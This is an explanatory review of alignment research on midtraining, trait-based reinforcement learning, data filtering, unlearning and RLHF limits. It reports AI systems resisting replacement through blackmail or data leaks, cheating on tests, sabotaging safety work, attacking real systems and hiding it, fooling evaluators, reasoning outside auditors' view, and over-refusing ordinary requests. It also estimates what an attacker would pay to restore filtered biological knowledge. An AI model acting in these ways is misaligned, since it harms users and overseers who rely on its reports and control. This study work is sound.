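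The models learned fewer facts about the constitution when the researchers rewrote the same content as questions and answers. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts about the world mainly from documents, while chat data teaches it how to use what it knows. A model trained on chat transcripts about its values might learn only that an assistant says such things when asked.

Even with the documents, the model did not fully identify with the character. It answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the gap remained in Opus 4.5.

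The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning would undo the effect. They gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage throughout. But all of this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so the test can't show whether the advantage would survive long training on mathematics or programming, where nothing rewards good conduct.

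A separate experiment varied the reinforcement learning. Some of the harmful requests came with longer background instructions and a list of tools that were of no use for the request. Models trained partly on these versions improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. The gain was small, but it suggests that a model's good behaviour can depend on something as superficial as whether a prompt looks like chat.

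### One set of examples, two lessons

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one principle. A child who sees a parent return a lost wallet could conclude that one should be honest, or that one should be honest only when people are watching. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to settle such ambiguities before fine-tuning by training pretrained models on documents that discuss the intended behaviour and the reasons for it. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its models should behave, and midtraining is training between pretraining and fine-tuning.

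In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained on different documents and then went through identical supervised fine-tuning on chats that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's documents explained them as a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy chose cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The fine-tuning data was the same, so the difference came from the documents.

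For a more serious test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were only short conversations, but the model then had to work as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee.

| Average misconduct | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
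|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to this result. The model seems to learn from the documents what the examples illustrate.

But when the researchers increased the number of example conversations to 80,000, Qwen3 32B did almost as well without the documents, provided the examples included written reasoning. Both versions then scored close to zero on the test, so a harder test might still show a difference between them. Like the advice dataset, this spec was about the same fault that the test measured.

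The team also compared specs with and without reasons. A model that had learned five rules without explanations sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced the rate to 2%, while a spec of the same length that added more detailed rules instead reduced it to 12%.

### A negative result at OpenAI

Other documents had much less effect in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The team made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini. They trained the first on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs choose the right action, the second on the same amount in which AIs choose the wrong one, and the third on neither. In a typical positive document, a film outline, an AI that monitors another AI's code decides to be honest about what it finds.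 All three versions then went through the same SFT and reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the version trained on good AIs ranked first and the one trained on bad AIs ranked last, as expected. The differences shrank as the tests became less like the documents. On five of seven chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad AIs scored about the same. On agent tests, which included secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible programming tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. The version trained on good AIs came first on some of these tests and last on another.

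On every chat test, models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as models trained on neither. On a test of difficult moral trade-offs, the stories about bad AIs helped more than the stories about good ones. The OpenAI team had no good explanation, but suggested that reading about misconduct might make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later. The result counts against the simple theory that a model becomes like the AIs it has read about, so removing stories about bad AIs from pretraining may help less than that theory predicts.

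### Why the experiments disagree

The amount of text is unlikely to be the reason, since the largest collection of constitution documents was about as big as OpenAI's, but the designs differ in other ways.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Claude's constitution, stories about good AIs | A spec with reasons | Fictional AIs making good or bad choices |
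| Later training | General chat; in some runs, rewards for harmlessness | Conversations that follow the spec | Reasoning, mathematics and code |
| Agent tests | Blackmail and similar dilemmas | An AI that faces replacement | Covert rule-breaking, cheating |

The results disagree less when the tests are similar. In a blackmail scenario among OpenAI's chat tests, the version trained on good AIs behaved better than the other two. OpenAI's agent tests measured other faults, including cheating on programming tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

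The absence of safety training probably matters too. OpenAI left it out to isolate the effect of the documents. If documents work mainly by changing how a model interprets later examples of good conduct, as the results for model spec midtraining suggest, they should do little when no such examples follow. But the fall from 65% to 19% at Anthropic occurred with only general chat data after the documents, though that kind of data did contain some safety examples and showed an assistant behaving normally.

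The difference in the documents' content is less clear than it looks, because OpenAI's stories also explained why the AI rejected the alternative. But those stories were about many unrelated fictional AIs, whereas Anthropic's documents described a character that the model would later have to play.

OpenAI's long training in reasoning may also have removed the documents' influence, as its team concluded for the tests least similar to the documents. Anthropic's test of persistence doesn't contradict this, because its reinforcement learning rewarded the same conduct that the documents taught. A developer would have to train models on each set of documents, followed by each kind of later training, to find out which difference matters. Some of the smaller differences in OpenAI's results may also be due to chance, because each version had only one run.

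### Rewarding good traits

The results so far come mainly from SFT and training on documents, but Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They listed 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations in 12 fields that call for these traits. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one, a manager wants to update the software of 620 working warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good response recommends a safer workaround, or an update limited to a few robots that are charging.

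These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training without them. The model trained on traits scored higher on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and good conduct, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

A version trained only on health conversations gives the clearest evidence of carry-over. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 13.6% to 40%, a large gain from training on a different subject, though the score was still poor.

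The team also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. In this experiment, training made a model safer when it rewarded good conduct, but not when it rewarded doing what users ask.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model trained on traits fully or partly refused 23.9% of requests in the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the model trained on traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. On 16 tests built from real user conversations, which are harder to recognise as tests, the average gain was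 3.6 points, well below the overall average, though those tests may also have measured different faults.

Good conduct was also harder to undo in the model trained on traits. When the models were told to play a careless medical adviser, its average score on health tests fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered the trait-trained model's score on one health test by 0.31, nearly as much as the 0.35 drop for a model without the training. On a general test of misalignment, however, its score dropped by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model. Trait training seems to have stopped the damage from spreading beyond medical answers without preventing it there. In this fine-tuning comparison, the model without trait training had gone through no reinforcement learning at all, so reinforcement learning of any kind might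 have had the same effect.

In an outside replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B with public data and 100 steps of GRPO, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect their data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. If the effect depends this much on data and model, a developer can't assume it will appear.

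Good conduct may not be a single trait that training could improve all at once. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many safety tests. If one trait controlled the results, a model that did well on one test should do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, though this was more than chance would produce. A single factor accounted for 28% of the variation. Some of what makes a model behave well is shared between situations, but most of it seems to be specific to each one.

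### Good behaviour that stops at the edge of the training

Ordinary safety training can leave a model behaving much better in the situations it covers than in those it doesn't. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on automatically graded tasks and then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. As Jagadeesh and colleagues recount, the model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. After the researchers applied RLHF with chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but continued to misbehave in agent tasks, which a developer who tested only conversations would have missed.

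Changing the instructions during training helped more. If training prompts tell the model to cheat, it is less likely to cheat later when no prompt asks it to. This technique, called inoculation prompting, also reduced the wider misconduct in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. However, the model may still cheat when a prompt invites it to.

An earlier study, by Hofmann and colleagues in 2024, found the same pattern in how language models judge speakers of African American English. When asked about African Americans directly, the models mostly gave favourable descriptions. When they saw only a passage written in the dialect, they associated its author with negative traits and less prestigious jobs. Training with human feedback made the open statements more favourable but did not reduce the hidden prejudice. People comparing responses could easily notice an insulting description, but a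 slightly worse job suggestion for someone who writes in dialect is hard to spot in any single answer. Those models are old now, so the result is best read as an example of how a training signal can miss a behaviour.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured carry-over for opinions in a more controlled way. They trained base models with 7 to 8 billion weights on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans, for example, answer differently, and varied the share of training answers from each side. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models leaned further to one side than their data did. On other questions, they leaned the same way but less strongly. Once about 70% of the answers came from one side, making the data more one-sided had little effect on these other questions.

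The team then tried to remove the leaning from Llama 3.1 8B. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set of answers removed it, whatever the model's starting position. DPO on a balanced set left the model close to where it had started, and a strongly partisan model returned to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other side. GRPO could not bring some models to the middle with any mixture of answers. SFT also worked more reliably than DPO or reinforcement learning on planted faults.

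### The optimists' case

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, often deceived users or cheated on tests, and Leike worried that more of this training would make this behavior worse. Instead, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became better behaved over 2025. Leike's main evidence is automated auditing, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Fairly simple changes to the training data produced large improvements.

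One of his examples is agentic misalignment, which he reports has been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and it still misbehaved in less familiar situations. Opus 4.5 is a better example for his argument, because it did well without training on such scenarios. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of zero doesn't guarantee good conduct in every situation, and that their audits can't rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.

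Leike accepts that the hardest problem remains unsolved. Developers can still tell whether a model's behaviour is good by reading what it does, but this will become difficult once models work in ways people don't understand. He hopes to avoid solving that problem directly by building a model that matches people at alignment research and can be trusted to do it. He also notes that if simple training can easily make a model behave well, it can just as easily make one behave badly, which would mean that such training suppresses bad behaviour without erasing it.

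Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees with much of this about current models. He considers most of them pretty well aligned, and says he might trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person. But he is very worried about future models. The disagreement is mainly about whether the behaviour of today's models is evidence about much more capable ones.

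In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now works more on immediate safety problems. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents show that low rates of misconduct in tests had not carried over to everything the models were doing. The newer methods may still have some effect, since a model can behave better on average and still fail in a new kind of task.

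Leike's case also depends on people being able to read and understand what models do, and Lindsey reports that this is becoming harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. An audit that relies on written reasoning could therefore miss a bad motive behind a good answer, even though knowing the motive would help predict how the model will act in new situations.

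## Methods that keep a capability out or take it out

If a model lacks the knowledge needed to grow a dangerous virus, it matters less whether its good behavior carries over to every situation. Developers can try to keep such knowledge out during pretraining or remove it afterwards. Keeping it out has worked much better so far, though an attacker with the right text may be able to put it back for less than $100.

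### Filtering documents

The simplest way to keep a topic out of a model is to delete the documents about it before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter first searched each document for words such as "pathogen", using a blocklist that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check and went into the training set. The team then ran a small classifier on the rest and discarded those it classified as being about the hazardous topics. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the blocklist had flagged.

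The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and tested them on the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that presents each option separately and scores the model by the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

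The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on documents about hazardous biology. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

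### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Perfect filtering of the training data counts as erasure because the model never learns the capability. But a capability can count as erased and still take little training to teach.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time. They measured a similar cost in models that predict protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance of the largest model, which has 3 billion weights, for up to about $80.

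Both figures are for an attacker who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect good material on truly dangerous subjects to be harder to get. If so, a filter protects a model mainly by making an attacker find and sort the missing text. That may be a modest obstacle when the text came from the public web.

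Developers can make a filtered topic harder for a model to learn later by also training against it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of pretraining, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the weights to make some of the removed documents less probable. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it could predict them as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion weights.

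| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and training against the topic | 2.09 million |

Training against the topic made medicine about 20 times as hard to teach as filtering alone did, which is more than erasure requires. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so it may continue to grow with model size. But teaching the model medicine still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of its pretraining data.

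These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts. The unfiltered models in this experiment were also small and had been trained on much less text, so the filtered models had less medicine to learn to match them.

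### Filtering individual tokens

Deleting whole documents discards harmless text and can still miss a medical sentence in an article about farming. Models learn even from such fragments. GPT-2 picked up some French from short phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore trained a classifier to judge from context whether each token was medical, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They excluded the medical tokens from the loss and, in a second version, also replaced them with a blank marker. For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the neighbouring subject of biology than document filtering did.

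They measured the effect by how little computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered one on medical text. At the largest size, 1.8 billion weights, it would need one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's training computation if medical tokens had been replaced, and about one-thirtieth if whole documents had been deleted. The effect grew with model size. One filtered model, when asked about bone cysts, described them as a type of bacteria.

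The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to restore that knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that disturbs activations. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

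The attack also took fewer resources relative to pretraining as the models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. This may be because they trained every size on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. We can't infer much from either result about the largest commercial models, which are far bigger than any of these.

### Why unlearned models relearn quickly

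Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model without pretraining it again. Some make the unwanted text less probable while continuing to train on other text, and others make the model's predictions about the unwanted text as uncertain as possible. Deeb and Roger found that retraining brings most of the knowledge back after several such methods. An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the problem extends beyond these methods.

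Researchers pretrained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical, which would count as nearly perfect unlearning if judged by outputs alone. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. The same happened with models that were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

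This is probably because fine-tuning changes the weights only as much as the loss requires. A fairly small change can stop the Korean from affecting the output, and after that, removing what underlies it would not lower the loss further. Preference fine-tuning has the same weakness, because its loss also depends only on the probabilities the model gives to its outputs.

### Copying the outputs into a new network

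The same experiment pointed to a remedy. When a network with random weights learned to copy the English-only model, it was about as slow to learn Korean afterwards as the English-only model itself. The perfect teacher in that experiment isn't available in practice, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Use an unlearning method to suppress the capability in the trained model.
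2. Create a new network of the same design with random weights.
3. Run both on unlabelled pretraining text, and train the new network to match the suppressed model's probabilities for each next token.

Distillation means training one network on another's outputs. The text in the third step still includes Korean, but the new network learns from the suppressed model's predictions instead of the words that actually came next, and those predictions contain very little Korean.

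Training a new network to copy a suppressed model's outputs helps because the new network doesn't inherit what is still hidden in the old weights. The original model must be well suppressed, however. In the arithmetic experiment, the model suppressed with RMU had lost much of its addition and subtraction and could still do a little multiplication and division. The network that copied it was less resistant to relearning than those that copied better-suppressed models. A model that had only learned to refuse would probably be a poor one to copy, since it might refuse a question about nerve agents and still predict the next line of a chemistry paper.

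Distillation into random weights amounts to another long training run. To save some of this cost, the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model instead of starting afresh:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ denotes the weights, *N* is random noise and β sets its size. The new network is the suppressed model when α is 0, and starts from random weights when α and β are both 1. A larger α destroys more of what the old weights held, so the model resists relearning better but takes longer to repair.

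At its strongest setting, this method was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking every document.

The results were weaker when the team started from Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary pretrained model, and tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Distillation slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two. The researchers suspect they trained the damaged model too briefly, because they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining.

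### Putting knowledge in removable parts

Filtering and distillation each produce a model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wanted to offer virology capabilities only to vaccine researchers, while still serving everyone else, would need two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both from one training run. AE Studio, a technology company, developed the method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), with Anthropic.

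Each layer of a GRAM model has its usual MLP, called the core, and several much smaller ones, called modules. Each module is reserved for one sensitive topic. The layer adds together the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where *h* is the list of activations entering or leaving, *E* is what each part computes, and *m*_i is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off.

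When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module on this text but only sometimes updates the core's shared weights, so most of what the model learns about virology is stored in the module. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. Deleting a module after training removes most of what the model learned about the module's topic.

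The main test used an 800-million-weight model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. The four modules can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations, and filtering the training data would need a separate training run for each. With a module deleted, the model did about as badly on that topic as a model trained on filtered data, and its general performance hardly changed.

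It also resisted relearning about as well as the filtered model, whereas an unlearned model recovered most of its ability. But the relearning attack used only about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to restore part of the ability.

GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no topic labels. With the modules off, the GRAM model predicted the sensitive text only as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, while a filtered model did as well as an ordinary model after 85%. Such figures stay fairly high even when removal works well, because much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English. A filter treats unlabelled virology as general text and lets it through. In GRAM, a module that has begun to specialise in virology seems to absorb much of what the model learns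 from the unlabelled virology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reported a similar advantage for an earlier method at removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia when some labels were wrong.

In tests with up to 5 billion weights, larger models with the module deleted fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed topics. But Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models were still better at those topics than the smaller ones. If a capability becomes dangerous at some fixed level, a large enough model might reach that level even with the module deleted.

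According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and may never do so. How GRAM would interact with RLHF is also unknown. RLHF could strengthen or weaken the separation between the module and the shared weights. For instance, RLHF on conversations about virology might add to the shared weights some of the knowledge that only the module was meant to hold.

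### Knowledge from outside, and skills without a text

A model can use knowledge it never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents. A person who already has the document has little need of the model for a question the abstract answers, but a capable model could still help by searching many papers, combining them and explaining which step went wrong.

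Filtering also needs a boundary around the topic. *Deep Ignorance* took its boundary from an existing benchmark, and its blocklist removed many harmless documents. The boundary is harder to draw in cybersecurity, where attacking and defending a system require largely the same knowledge. Even in biology and chemistry, filtering doesn't always work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering succeeded in several experiments, but one attempt, in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, was ineffective. The review suggests that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a niche topic within one.

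Removing dangerous text from the training data may not keep out every dangerous skill, because a model may develop some of them from harmless text. An agent that can write programs, read manuals and recover from its mistakes might work out how to break into a computer without having read about it. Language models can also piece together facts that no single training document states. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how often harmless data produces dangerous abilities in practice. Reinforcement learning makes the question more pressing, because it can teach a model to combine skills into procedures that were absent from pretraining.

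### Refusals and dispositions after filtering

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject still has to respond sensibly to questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with medical tokens replaced refused about twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones.

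They suggest that the token-filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar words, which is easier than determining whether a request is harmful. But filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to train one to discuss neurology and refuse requests about infectious disease.

Filtering is much less useful against dispositions than against knowledge. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic or other harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that knowledge and dispositions differ in how much a model has to learn. The details of a laboratory technique appear in a small number of documents, and a model that misses them can't easily guess them. Being rude takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to have seen rudeness to recognise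 and avoid it. This explanation also fits OpenAI's finding that stories about badly behaved AIs did not make a model worse in chat tests.

### How the methods compare with preference fine-tuning

| Method | What it changes | Cost | Resistance to relearning | Use against dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference fine-tuning | How probable each response is | Under 2% of pretraining computation for InstructGPT | Low; even harmless training can weaken refusals | Its main use, with uneven results |
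| Unlearning | Predictions or activations on chosen text | Low | Low; often fails within a few hundred steps | Mostly aimed at knowledge and skills |
| Filtering documents | Which documents the model reads | Under 1% of training computation, but needs a new pretraining run | Up to 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*; much less in some other tests | Poor; can make safety training less effective |
| Filtering tokens | Which words the model learns from | A classifier for every token and a new pretraining run | 13 times that of unlearning at 1.8 billion weights | Not tested |
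| Filtering and training against the topic | Pretraining text, plus reversed steps on removed text | One extra step in 50 and a new pretraining run | 20 times that of filtering at 1 billion weights | Not tested |
| Distillation after unlearning | All or most of the weights | 60% to 80% of retraining at the strongest setting | Similar to filtering in small models | Not tested; the copy would probably inherit what the original shows |
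| Modular pretraining | Where the network stores a topic | About one pretraining run for all versions | Similar to filtering against a small attack | Not tested |

The methods that resist relearning best all need pretraining or something close to it, so they are of little use to a company that builds on someone else's finished model. Developers who control pretraining can combine these methods with later safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to direct changes to its activations. Preference fine-tuning would still be needed to teach such a model how to behave, including what to do when a user pastes in a document that the filter removed.

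## What a safety guarantee would require

A developer could combine filtering with preference fine-tuning and get a safer model, but a guarantee has to be more specific than "safer". It needs a limit on harm, and it has to state the inputs and the later training for which that limit holds:

$$\Pr_{y \sim \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,y \text{ is harmful}\,\right] \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } \theta' \in T(\theta)$$

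Here θ denotes the weights of the finished model, and *T*(θ) contains every set of weights that the permitted later training could produce, including θ itself. *X* is the set of inputs the guarantee covers, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of a harmful response.

Changing these parts gives very different promises. Behavioural removal is the case in which ε is zero, *X* contains every possible input and nobody trains the model further. A company might promise only that the average rate across ordinary conversations stays below ε. A promise that covers retraining by an attacker must also include a limit on how much the attacker trains the model, because enough data and computing power can teach a model almost anything.

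An average offers little protection against someone who searches for the worst input in *X*. Such a person might also split a dangerous project into a hundred harmless-looking questions, so that no single response exceeds the limit. To cover this, a guarantee would have to apply the limit to everything a user receives, counted as one response.

### Seven conditions

Preference fine-tuning would provide this kind of safety guarantee if seven conditions held. A company can come closer to meeting them by hosting its model on its own servers than by publishing the weights.

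| Condition | Hosted model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators recognise the harm | Approximated for harm that a reader can see; out of reach for harm that experts miss | The same, but nobody can correct mistakes in downloaded copies |
| The behaviour occurs in training | Approximated with hostile prompts and failures from real use; out of reach for unknown triggers | Approximated with hostile prompts; out of reach for unknown triggers |
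| The lesson covers every setting of use | Approximated, since the company can restrict the settings | Out of reach, since users choose the settings |
| The objective allows zero or a proven bound | Approximated by bounds on an average | The same |
| The change survives later training | Met against outsiders while the weights stay secret; the company's own updates need new tests | Out of reach against a determined attacker |
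| The model does not withhold the behaviour during training | Nobody can establish this yet, but monitoring may catch some failures | Nobody can establish this yet, and nobody monitors most copies |
| Somebody can check the result | Approximated for the kinds of input tested | Approximated before release only |

### Harm that evaluators miss

Preference fine-tuning can penalise harm only if the evaluators recognise it. In early RLHF work led by Paul Christiano at OpenAI in 2017, researchers tried to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The evaluators compared its attempts using only video, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

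A 2023 survey led by Stephen Casper, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected failures of this kind from every stage of RLHF. It separated problems that better practice might fix from those it considered fundamental. One fundamental problem was that people cannot judge performance well on tasks that are too hard for them.

Random mistakes are less of a problem than shared ones. If each judge were wrong 27% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would be wrong about 13% of the time, and a larger panel would be wrong less often. But if nobody on the panel knows that a recommended dose is dangerous, adding more people like them won't help.

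Shared mistakes can even make a better reward model produce a worse result. Suppose a model answers harmfully 5% of the time and β is 0.1. The judges recognise half of the harmful answers and reject those 99% of the time, but they choose at random when they face the other half. A reward model that can't tell the recognised harmful answers from the unrecognised ones learns a 74.5% preference for the harmless answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.07 points. Ideal training then reduces harmful answers to about 1.2 in a million.

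The second reward model predicts the judges' choices more accurately than the first. It distinguishes harm that the judges recognise from harm that they miss, and it gives the missed harm the same score as a harmless answer. After ideal training with this model, 2.6% of answers are still harmful, more than 20,000 times the rate with the first model. Practically all of these answers contain harm that the judges miss.

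Comparisons are also weak evidence of safety because they only rank responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which scored harm with a model trained on both comparisons and "safe" or "unsafe" labels. Five responses to a prompt give five labels but ten comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The model may then score a harmless response as unsafe because it was repeatedly ranked below even safer ones.

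Safe RLHF's older scoring model was also sensitive to keywords. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the assistant replied that this was unrealistic without a lockpick and suggested a locksmith. The model gave this reply a harm score of 0.80, while one that Pandit and colleagues trained on labels alone gave it 0.05. The newer model agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time, which may be accurate enough to improve an assistant but is far too inaccurate to certify a failure rate of a few in a million.

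### When the model shapes its own grader

Developers often try to correct the reward model during training by repeatedly collecting comparisons of the language model's latest responses and retraining the reward model on them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that this loop can entrench mistakes, because the language model's responses determine what the reward model learns next.

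They worked out what the language model would have to maximise to take this effect into account. It is the current reward plus a correction:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\ I(x,y)\rangle$$

The vector *I*(*x*, *y*) describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if that model's training data gave slightly more weight to the response *y*. The vector *ḡ* is the direction of parameter change that would raise the language model's average reward. Their inner product therefore estimates whether producing *y* now would raise or lower later rewards. If the reward model overrates a response, accurate feedback will lower its score, so the correction is negative and reduces the incentive to produce that response.

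Standard RLHF omits the correction. It pushes the language model towards responses that the current reward model overrates, and the reward model then learns mainly from such responses. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. In a simulation where they knew the true value of every action, standard training approached the best action and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values.

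They also tested the correction on Llama 3.2 1B over 500 rounds of training, with another language model supplying the preferences. A judge model compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA. Ignoring ties, it chose the corrected version over the standard one 63% of the time. This correction calculated the reward model's error from the true preferences, which a developer could not do for every response. When they instead estimated the error from changes in the reward model, the figure was 55%, and nearly half of the comparisons were ties.

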